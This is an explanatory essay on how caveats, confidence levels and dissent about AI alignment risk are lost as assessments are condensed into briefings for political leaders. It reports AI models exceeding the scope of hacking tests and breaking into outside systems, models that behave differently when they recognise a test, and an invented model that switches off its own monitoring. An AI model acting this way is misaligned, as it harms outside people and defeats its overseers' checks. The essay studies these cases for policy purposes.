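# How Uncertainty About AI Risk Is Lost or Kept in Briefings to Political Leaders

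## What has to survive when a risk assessment becomes a briefing?

A risk assessment is a written judgement about what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would cause. Governments receive such assessments about advanced AI from the companies that build it, from outside evaluators and from their own scientists. Many of these assessments cover alignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, with harmful results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the term "loss of control" for severe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

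The ministers who have to act on AI risk assessments seldom read them. They get a briefing, a few pages or a few minutes of talk that somebody has cut down from a longer text. The authors' account of how unsure they are is the easiest part to cut.

### Four parts of one judgement

Take an invented sentence about an invented system:

> There is about a 10% chance that Model X will switch off its own monitoring within a year, provided it has no open internet access. We have low confidence in this estimate, and one of our five reviewers puts the chance at 40%.

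The 10% is the **likelihood**, which is the probability of a stated event, given in words or as a number. The event matters as much as the figure, because a 10% chance that a model switches off its monitoring is very different from a 10% chance of catastrophe.

The **confidence level**, such as "low", describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, and is stated separately from likelihood. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a new AI model might also put a risk from it at 50%, but an afternoon of testing could change that figure a lot. In *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the UK government asks its intelligence analysts to rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and fast-changing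 the subject is. A short statement with the rating explains where the remaining doubt comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. A minister who reads it may prefer to pay for more tests before deciding anything.

"Provided it has no open internet access" is a **caveat**, a stated limit, condition or assumption on which a judgement depends. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts to state any assumption the argument depends on and to explain what it would mean for the judgement if that assumption were wrong. By that standard the sentence about Model X is incomplete, because it leaves out how the 10% figure would change if the model had open internet access.

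The reviewer's estimate of 40% is the **dissent**, a recorded judgement by a qualified contributor that differs from the main one. Dissent is easy to confuse with low confidence, which means that the team finds its own evidence thin. The reviewer looked at the same evidence as the team and reached an estimate four times higher.

An American intelligence analyst would not have been allowed to write that sentence, because ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule is meant to avoid confusion, since a hurried reader could take "low confidence" to mean "low chance".

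Each of the four parts can disappear while the other three stay:

- **Without the likelihood:** "Model X could switch off its monitoring within a year, even without internet access. Confidence is low, and one of five reviewers is more worried than the rest." The reader cannot tell whether "could" means 1% or 60%.
- **Without the confidence level:** "There is about a 10% chance that Model X will switch off its monitoring within a year if it has no internet access. One of five reviewers says 40%." The main figure now looks like a measured failure rate, of the sort an engineer might quote for a pump.
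- **Without the caveat:** "There is about a 10% chance that Model X will switch off its monitoring within a year. Confidence is low, and one of five reviewers says 40%." A minister who then approves a version with internet access is relying on a number that nobody gave her.
- **Without the dissent:** "There is about a 10% chance that Model X will switch off its monitoring within a year if it has no internet access. Confidence is low." The reader assumes that the experts agreed.

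None of these four versions required inventing anything. They are all cases of **compression**, which means shortening an assessment in a way that leaves out some of its likelihood, confidence, caveats or dissent.

Reviewers can also dissent while agreeing on how likely a harm is. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the developer Anthropic's account of the risks of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A briefing that said only "Outside reviewers agree that the risk is low" would be accurate, but it would omit the possible threshold crossing, which bears on what to do next.

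**Calibration** is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It describes a record of forecasts, so a single sentence in a briefing can't show it. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why his analysts could not express future outcomes in percentages as weather forecasters did. Part of the answer is that weather forecasters get feedback every day. An analyst who judges a rare event may wait years for feedback, and an analyst whose "10%" reached the minister as "could" will never get it, because no outcome can prove "could" wrong.

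### The briefing chain

The briefing chain is the series of people and documents that carry an assessment from analyst to leader to public. For AI risk in Britain, it has roughly six links.

A risk assessment comes from the developer or an outside evaluator. The developer's version is usually a risk report, a published assessment of the harm its AI models could cause. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the treatment of misalignment in high-stakes settings runs from page 17 to at least page 83. The report breaks its argument into numbered claims and attaches a likelihood to many of them. For example, it judges it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. Four claims support that judgment, and none is stated more strongly than "unlikely". Anthropic reaches the stronger wording by combining them, which works only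 if they do not all share the same flaw. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. An official who copies only "very unlikely" into a briefing quotes the report accurately but omits the supporting claims, the condition for combining them and the limitations.

The government institute comes next. In Britain this is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science department that does its own research on advanced models and works with developers and other governments. Its scientists write for officials, who turn the material into advice for a minister. Special advisers, who are political appointees, read that advice and consider what the government can defend and announce. The minister reads or hears what remains. A press office then writes lines for journalists, and the public gets the journalists'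 version.

The middle steps in passing on a risk assessment are almost never public, but the last ones sometimes are. For example, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from AISI's four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and The Straits Times reported it in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

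People at each link mostly see only what those before them passed on, so losses add up. A press officer cannot restore a caveat that an official took out two weeks earlier. If a caveat had a four-in-five chance of surviving each of the five handovers, it would reach the public about one time in three.

Some assessments reach political leaders directly from the evaluator. In September 2026 METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee on incidents involving AI agents, and METR published the full written version as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Senators could hear the evaluator and check the text, though staff still had to decide which paragraphs to mark.

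### Why alignment risk is hard to state

Flood engineers can count past floods, but there have been no losses of control over AI to count, and Bengio and colleagues describe these scenarios as hypothesised. Smaller incidents have now occurred, but a count of them can mean little without its caveats.

In the summer of 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

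A month before that assessment, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is roughly one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Counting only the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, the rate is one in 2.3 million. A briefer could therefore cite a source for either "one run in five" or "one in 120 million" when describing the same company's models in the same season. Neither figure is the chance that a model in ordinary use will harm someone. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI describes its own incident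 as one of several across the sector in which agents acted in ways their operators had not intended. Those incidents show that such behaviour happens, but they provide far too little evidence to estimate a base rate.

Tests matter partly because a model's behaviour in use is hard to observe, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests before release do not reliably predict that behaviour, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the reverse of the natural fear that models behave better when tested, which would make tests too reassuring. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test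 was for, correctly or incorrectly, shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. One company's study of six models does not settle which way tests usually err, but it does mean that an adviser cannot assume they err in a particular direction and correct for it.

Experts also disagree about causes, which is harder to convey in a briefing than a gap between two numbers. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

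After the hacking exercise, Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed, XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Better training would mean the risk has fallen, but if the models behaved better because they recognized the test, the improvement may vanish outside the laboratory. The scores are the same under either explanation, so a briefing that gives only the scores omits the disagreement, which a minister would need to know about.

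Finally, companies hold most of the evidence. Developers know what went wrong in training and how a model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues list this imbalance among the main obstacles for policymakers. Anthropic's first search found three of the four break-ins. It had missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed only while assembling material for METR. Outside review helps, but reviewers have to explain its limits, because a reader who sees only "independently reviewed" cannot tell how much evidence the reviewers had. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments without altering any conclusion. Anthropic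 gave METR access to far more of its private data for a later review of automated research, again with a right to redact.

### When a shortening does harm

Ministers still need a short briefing, because they have only minutes for a subject like this one and may not read a full assessment. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose main text runs to about page 147, includes a three-page executive summary. ODNI has rules about conveying uncertainty, but it also tells analysts to put one clear main message up front.

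Some compression is necessary. A workable test for which cuts matter is that **a cut is harmful when it could change the decision of a reader who would have understood the full version.** ODNI has a stricter standard for accuracy, under which the customer should receive the message the analyst meant to send. The test here allows a briefing to leave out part of that message, including technical detail the reader could not have used, as long as the decision would stay the same.

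Whether an adviser can safely cut something from a briefing depends on the decision as well as the text, so the adviser needs to know the leader's decision threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a minister is deciding whether a tax office may use Model X, and would pay for a second monitoring system if the chance of trouble were above 5%. The main estimate of 10% and the dissenter's 40% are both above that threshold, so leaving out the dissenter saves her time without affecting that decision. If the second system were expensive and her threshold were 20%, the main estimate would be below it and the dissenter's well above it. Leaving out the dissenter would then remove her best reason to ask another question.

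Even careful authors may fail this test. Bengio and colleagues state near the top of their chapter on loss of control that expert opinion on its likelihood varies greatly, but they omit this disagreement from the paragraph on loss of control in their executive summary. A minister deciding whether to fund preparations could well decide differently after learning that some specialists consider the danger implausible and others consider extinction possible.

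Omissions like these can make a risk sound either more alarming or more reassuring than it did in the original assessment. Removing the 10% from the sentence about Model X leaves only the alarming claim that the model could switch off its own monitoring, while removing the dissent makes the sentence more reassuring. AISI's *Technical primer* on the use of AI to build AI warns that automated research could speed up progress, but adds that there are reasons progress could also slow down. A briefing that kept only the warning would be more alarming than the primer, and one that quoted Anthropic's "very unlikely" without the limitations would be more reassuring than the company's own text.

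Choosing the gloomier version to be safe does not solve this, because overstating and understating the risk both do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

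## How much does a single word or number leave out?

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 that an attack would happen. The chairman and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

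Kent then asked the other members of the board what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. He told the story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and found this spread perhaps more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department. If the draft had contained a number, somebody on the board would have objected to it. Because it used a phrase instead, a fourfold disagreement went unrecorded, and the members did not know they disagreed until Kent asked.

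With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but gave up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On the second attempt they started from the odds and kept five steps:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
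| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They reserved "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody can estimate. They also banned modifiers in front of it, which would have ruled out the phrase "serious possibility".

Kent saw that a word could be correct under a shared table of probability terms and still have the wrong tone. "Improbable" is the correct term for a 30% chance, but it makes the event sound like something to ignore, and 30% is a lot if the event is important. He wrote that the way to avoid this was to use a few more words. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", rejected the whole scheme. They pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose it. Kent admitted that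 this was true and deplored it. The CIA's editors later wrote in a note introducing Kent's essay that his efforts to quantify had not prevailed.

A companion survey gave both sides some support. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on common phrases. The analysts largely agreed on "probably", with 90% of them within ten points of the most common answer, 75%. For "serious possibility", only about half came that close to the most common answer, and the replies ran from roughly 25% to 95%. In both groups, the most common reading of "could" was 50%. Some respondents may have chosen the middle of the scale because they had no firm view, and Wark ran the survey informally. Still, an adviser who shortens "a 10% chance that Model X will switch off its monitoring" to "Model X could switch off its monitoring"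 may leave many readers with a figure five times too high.

### A "fair chance" in Cuba

In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the Chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30%, but their written report gave the plan "a fair chance". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, later said he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". President Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. The landing in April failed, and Castro's forces killed or captured most of the roughly 1,400 exiles.

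The Joint Chiefs gave many caveats along with the phrase "fair chance." In the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, since published by the State Department, they wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They knew the exiles' fighting quality only from second- and third-hand reports, and asked for an independent inspection. They also used "fair chance" for different outcomes within the memo. In the annex they applied it to one of three objectives, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings, but in the conclusions they applied it to the ultimate success of the whole plan.

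Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. It is hard to know how much difference a figure would have made. The Chiefs were judging a plan to land near the city of Trinidad, which Kennedy later rejected as too conspicuous. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) recounts that the CIA then moved the landing to a bay surrounded by swamp, eighty miles from the mountains where the exiles were supposed to retreat if things went wrong. A figure of 30% would not necessarily have counted as a "no" either. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara recalled after the invasion that the Chiefs had considered the chances marginal and still wanted to try.

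Bates and Rosenbloom describe a worse omission, which came a few weeks after the "fair chance" memo. Officers who had inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and reported that the landing would fail without surprise. If both judgements were right, the chance of success was at most about 15%. But the Chiefs told the president that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

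### The British yardstick

Britain now has the kind of table that Kent wanted. A **probability yardstick** is an official table that ties words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, dates the first British version to its own work in the early 2000s. Under PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, from the office that sets standards for the profession, all government analysts who do such assessments use the yardstick in their products. The UK government published the current ranges in March 2025:

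| Term | Range | Gap before the next term |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% | 20% to 25% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% | 35% to 40% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | 50% to 55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% | 75% to 80% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% | 90% to 95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | none |

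The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. Defence Intelligence explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. The gaps cover about 30 of the 100 percentage points, and an analyst whose estimate falls into one has to move it to a neighbouring range. A 7% risk becomes either a "remote chance" or "highly unlikely", and no term covers a 50% chance.

The British probability yardstick helps only when writer and reader both use it. In its risk report, Anthropic judged severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely", which is not one of the yardstick's terms. An official who treated it as the yardstick's "highly unlikely" would be telling the minister that the chance was 10% to 20%, a range Anthropic did not give.

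Even the official terms mislead people who don't have the yardstick in front of them. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put percentages on 19 phrases. "Realistic possibility" produced the most varied answers. Ponce (2026) calculates in *Lost in the Middle* that the middle half of them spanned 50 percentage points, compared with fewer than ten in the yardstick. The UK government says it chose terms that match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but individual readers can still differ widely. The quiz-takers were internet volunteers, and trained officials would presumably do better. Newspaper readers probably would not, and Kucharski notes that the phrase often appears in headlines.

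### What rounding costs

The UK government uses words instead of numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% could look more precise than it is. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra precision adds any information. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The data covered 888,328 forecasts, all in percentages, made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

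The researchers first scored the original forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a verbal category and scored it again. With three equal categories, for example, everything above 67% became 83.3%. They measured the loss from rounding as the percentage by which the score got worse. They averaged within each question first, so their sample was 380 questions rather than 888,328 overlapping forecasts.

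Two categories correspond to verbs such as "we assess", which imply only that a statement is more likely true than false. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, which many analysts, as Friedman and colleagues point out, seem to use interchangeably with likelihood. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election included a seven-step likelihood scale, and its key judgements used none of the terms. The table gives the average worsening of the score:

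| Forecasters | Seven terms (American official table, 2015) | Seven equal ranges | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the best 2% of performers each year. Rounding worsened their scores by such large percentages partly because the scores were so good to begin with. Somebody who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to about 0.005, which is more than ten times worse but still excellent. The median increases are smaller, at 142% for two categories and 1.7% for the official seven terms, but vague language still worsens scores most when the forecaster is good.

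Rounding to the official American seven-term table made most forecasters very little less accurate, which supports the use of yardsticks. Much depends on where the categories are narrow. The table's lowest term covers only 1% to 5%, while the lowest of seven equal ranges runs from 0% to 14%. Rounding estimates within that 0% to 14% range made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average, compared with 2% in the middle of the scale. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme estimates made the average score 3% worse but slightly improved the median, which suggests that many of them had been overconfident.

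Scholars disagree about whether government analysts are overconfident. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, political psychologists often expect officials to be too certain, while other scholars think that professions which discourage analytic risks make them too timid. Coarse categories would restrain overconfident analysts but discard information from timid ones.

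*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, written by a former American analyst for The Cipher Brief, argues for an even coarser scale. The analyst says that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official seven-term framework, and that four broad categories would be easier to apply and "more accurate". This is a believable account of how busy analysts behave, but the claim about accuracy is weaker. A wide range is right more often only because it commits the analyst to less, and in the tournament, moving from seven categories to three raised the average loss from about 1% or 2% to 12%. Finer judgement did not seem to require mathematical expertise. An hour's training in probability and working in a team both helped, whereas education and numeracy predicted almost nothing once Friedman and colleagues had allowed for forecasting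 skill.

These results come from volunteers who forecast events an average of only 76 days ahead, so they are weak evidence about risks that may take years to appear. The method also assumed an ideal reader who takes every term to mean the midpoint of its official range. Kent's colleagues did not share one meaning even for a phrase they had agreed on themselves, so the loss in a real briefing is likely to be larger.

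### One word, two opposite decisions

The Brier score also doesn't account for what is at stake. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, a forecast of 4% worsens the expected score by only about 0.0015, even though the same error can have very serious consequences for a minister who relies on the forecast.

If a precaution costs £1 billion and would avert a £50 billion loss, the minister's decision threshold is a 2% probability of that loss. Above 2%, the expected loss without the precaution (the probability multiplied by £50 billion) is more than the £1 billion cost.

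Her analysts report a "remote chance". If they mean 0.1%, the expected loss is £50 million, and she should refuse the £1 billion precaution because it would waste £950 million on average. If they mean 4%, the expected loss is £2 billion, and she should buy the precaution because it would save £1 billion on average. Both figures fit the yardstick. If she assumes the middle of the range, 2.5%, she will buy the precaution whichever figure they mean.

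The other six terms all start at about 10% or higher, and any of them would justify buying. Whether the risk is "unlikely" or "likely" therefore makes no difference to her decision. She needs finer distinctions below 5%, where the yardstick has only one term. If the precaution cost half the possible loss, the threshold would be 50%, and the yardstick would work quite well. It works worst when the harm is enormous and the precaution comparatively cheap, which is how advocates of precautions against severe alignment risk usually describe their case.

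Giving the number along with the word would solve this if analysts can tell 0.1% from 4%. The forecasting tournament cannot show that anyone can do so for loss of control over AI, because its questions had answers within months. Analysts who can't tell the difference can report how unsure they are of the number.

### One number, two states of knowledge

Suppose the analysts write "4%". They might have a firm estimate of 4% that no feasible research would change. Or they might think the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 7.5%, depending on a fact about the system they have not yet established. The average of those two figures is also 4%.

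If the minister has to decide today, the difference doesn't affect her choice. The expected loss is £2 billion in both cases, so she should spend £1 billion to avoid it.

If she can find out more first, the two cases come apart. With the mixed estimate, there is an even chance that research will show the risk to be 0.5%. She would then skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of £0.25 billion. There is an equal chance that it will show 7.5%, and then she would pay the £1 billion. Her expected cost is

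½ × £0.25 billion + ½ × £1 billion = £0.625 billion.

That is £0.375 billion less than acting at once, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for the research. If the 4% is firm, the research is worth nothing, because she would buy the precaution anyway.

The minister would learn from a label of "low confidence" that the mixed estimate is shaky, but not whether to pay for research. If the candidate figures were 3% and 5%, the analysts might be just as unsure which was right, but research would still be worthless to her because both figures are above her 2% threshold. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, argue that "confidence" mixes up three things with different implications for decisions: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinion ranges, and how far new information might shift the estimate. The minister needs to know whether the range crosses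 2% and whether research could establish which side the true figure is on.

The calculation assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss, that research always finds the right figure, that the minister cares only about the average cost, and that waiting costs nothing. If the precaution prevented only half the loss, her threshold would double to 4%, the same as the estimate. Research would then be worth slightly more, up to about £0.44 billion, because without it she would have no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

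The assumption that waiting costs nothing is the least realistic one when the danger is already present. Suppose that the percentages describe the risk over one year, spread evenly, and that the precaution protects only from the day she buys it. If the true figure is 7.5%, each month of delay costs the country an expected £0.31 billion or so. That figure has an even chance of being the true one, so a month's wait costs about £0.16 billion on average, and the most she should pay for the research falls from £0.375 billion to about £0.22 billion. If the research would take longer than about ten weeks, the expected loss from waiting is greater than the value of the research, and she should buy the precaution now even if the research is free.

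She may have a better option if she can pay for the precaution monthly, at the same £1 billion a year. She could start it at once, commission three months of research, and cancel if the answer turned out to be 0.5%. Her expected cost would be about £0.72 billion, not counting the researchers' pay.

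## Why do caveats disappear between the analyst and the minister?

The minister with the £1 billion precaution could work out what research was worth only because she knew how uncertain the 4% was. A real minister may never learn how uncertain such a number is. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, guidance for British government analysts, warns that even if they explain uncertainty carefully to their immediate client, the central number may be all that reaches more senior people. Some people argue that advisers should leave uncertainty out on purpose, but caveats also get lost unintentionally.

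### Conclusions travel without their evidence

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon described a habit they called **uncertainty absorption**. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence, then passes on only the conclusion. The recipient cannot check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust the sender, which gives the sender considerable influence.

Weick (2019) recalls in *Evolving Reactions* that March and Simon wanted to "replace fancy with fact" in the study of organisations. But their concept of uncertainty absorption describes how offices work and does not measure how much doubt disappears. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since ministers cannot read every risk report themselves.

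Caveats can disappear when each person treats the previous conclusion as a fact, even if everyone judges their own step correctly. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that Model X can recognise a test. An official shortens this to "Model X recognises tests" and estimates that such a model has a 70% chance of passing an inspection it ought to fail. An adviser takes the false pass for granted and estimates a 70% chance that the tax office will then use the model without a second check. The minister reads that this outcome is "likely". If each event can happen only after the one before it, the actual probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which is "unlikely" on the British yardstick.

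### What retelling does to a message

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, tracked what happens to a message about risk as people repeat it. They set up 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. Without access to the articles, that person then talked with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person explained triclosan from memory to a third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 separate pieces of information in the transcripts and followed each one down the chains.

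In the most fully described chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the end, all of them distorted. Participants also added seven pieces of their own, two of which lasted to the end.

Across the 15 chains, the most information was lost at the first two positions. After that, each remaining piece had about a one-in-five chance of being lost at each handover. The messages in different chains also became less alike. At the start, an average of 53% of the pieces in one chain's message were missing from another's, and by the tenth position the average was 87%. One group ended up discussing Greenpeace protests and another breastfeeding.

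Negative statements about triclosan lasted longer than reassuring ones. The researchers' fitted curves imply that about a quarter of the negative statements remained by the tenth person, compared with about a ninth of the positive ones. Participants who considered the chemical more dangerous tended to make the message more negative, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In computer simulations based on these results, even a balanced message passed along a chain of like-minded people drifted towards their initial opinion. If government departments behave like the simulation, the same assessment of alignment risk could become more reassuring in a ministry keen on AI and more alarming in one that fears it.

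The participants were members of the public, paid €15 each, with no document to consult and no professional duty to get it right. Officials usually have the text in front of them, so the loss rates probably don't carry over to written briefings. They may apply better when an adviser summarises a paper for a minister aloud and from memory. Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of information they tracked, but they did not count caveats separately, so the experiment does not show whether caveats disappear faster than facts.

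### Doubt fades in the middle of the chain

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of guidance systems for nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that two groups had the most doubts about the missiles' accuracy. One was the engineers closest to the work, who knew what had gone into the figures. The other was outsiders who distrusted the whole programme or backed a rival technology, such as bombers. The people in between, who supported the programme and used its results without producing them, were the most certain. MacKenzie called this pattern the **certainty trough**, because a graph of doubt against distance from the work dips in the middle.

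Most people in the briefing chain for AI risk trust the test results but did not run the tests. The AISI scientists who tested Mythos 5 could see what the model had done in each of the 43 runs. An official two steps later sees only a percentage, and she has good reason to trust it because her own government set up the institute. She may pass on the figure with more confidence than the scientists had, without deliberately removing any caveats.

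MacKenzie's certainty trough is a sketch based on historical research and interviews, and it has no units. The people closest to the work don't always have the most doubts, because developers can become attached to their own methods. That is one reason to want outside reviewers such as METR.

### Rewards for a single number

The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase **incredible certitude** for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions and don't mention uncertainty. One of his examples is a March 2010 estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. The office predicted that the health care reform then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the figure depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond to the reform.

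Manski also repeats a story about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson supposedly replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The story may not be true, but analysts tell it to one another and learn from it to expect that leaders will want a single number.

British analysts face a milder version of the same request. According to the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit, the people who commission an analysis may ask for a "best estimate" because it is easier to pass on. The guidance recommends giving ranges wherever possible. It also recommends that analysts see later documents before they go out, if they can, which would let them restore caveats that had been cut.

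Analysts can contribute to the loss by writing caveats that are hard to use. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit advises against long lists and recommends putting two or three caveats at the top, with an explanation of what each means for the decision. An official who has to cut a page from a submission cannot tell which caveats in a long, unexplained list matter, and may reasonably drop them all.

Analysts sometimes have an incentive to hedge, because hedging makes them harder to blame. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts working on the Middle East, which found the forecasts too cautious on the whole. Two smaller studies of American intelligence judgements gave mixed results. The pressure to hedge or to sound certain probably depends on the job. An analyst risks blame for a confident mistake, while the official who turns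 the assessment into advice has to produce something a minister can act on.

### Summaries written by AI

AI systems now do some of the shortening. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a finding:

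- A result about particular participants becomes a general claim, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- The past tense becomes the present, so that what happened in one sample seems to hold everywhere.
- A finding becomes a recommendation.

The researchers also compared AI summaries of a set of medical articles with summaries by human experts. The odds of containing one of these broad claims were nearly five times higher for the AI summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad claims more likely. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in roughly 70% of cases, while the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a broader claim is not always wrong. The ten models they tested date from early 2025 or before.

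Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, ran a test closer to what happens to a likelihood in a briefing. They took 1,200 medical documents containing 9,184 findings with a stated degree of certainty, such as "possible pneumonia", and asked three smaller models from 2025 to summarise them for doctors or rewrite them for patients. Only between a third and just over half of the findings appeared in the new text. Of those, fewer than half kept their original degree of certainty, and about two in five became definite statements. The models made a finding sound less certain only about 1% to 2% of the time, so the errors did not cancel out.

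An instruction to preserve uncertain statements helped, but the best result was only 63%. The versions for patients lost more than those for doctors, which is a bad sign for press lines if the pattern extends to politics. When Du and colleagues asked one of the models directly, it correctly identified the degree of certainty 78% of the time, so it could often recognise a hedge but didn't keep it when writing a summary.

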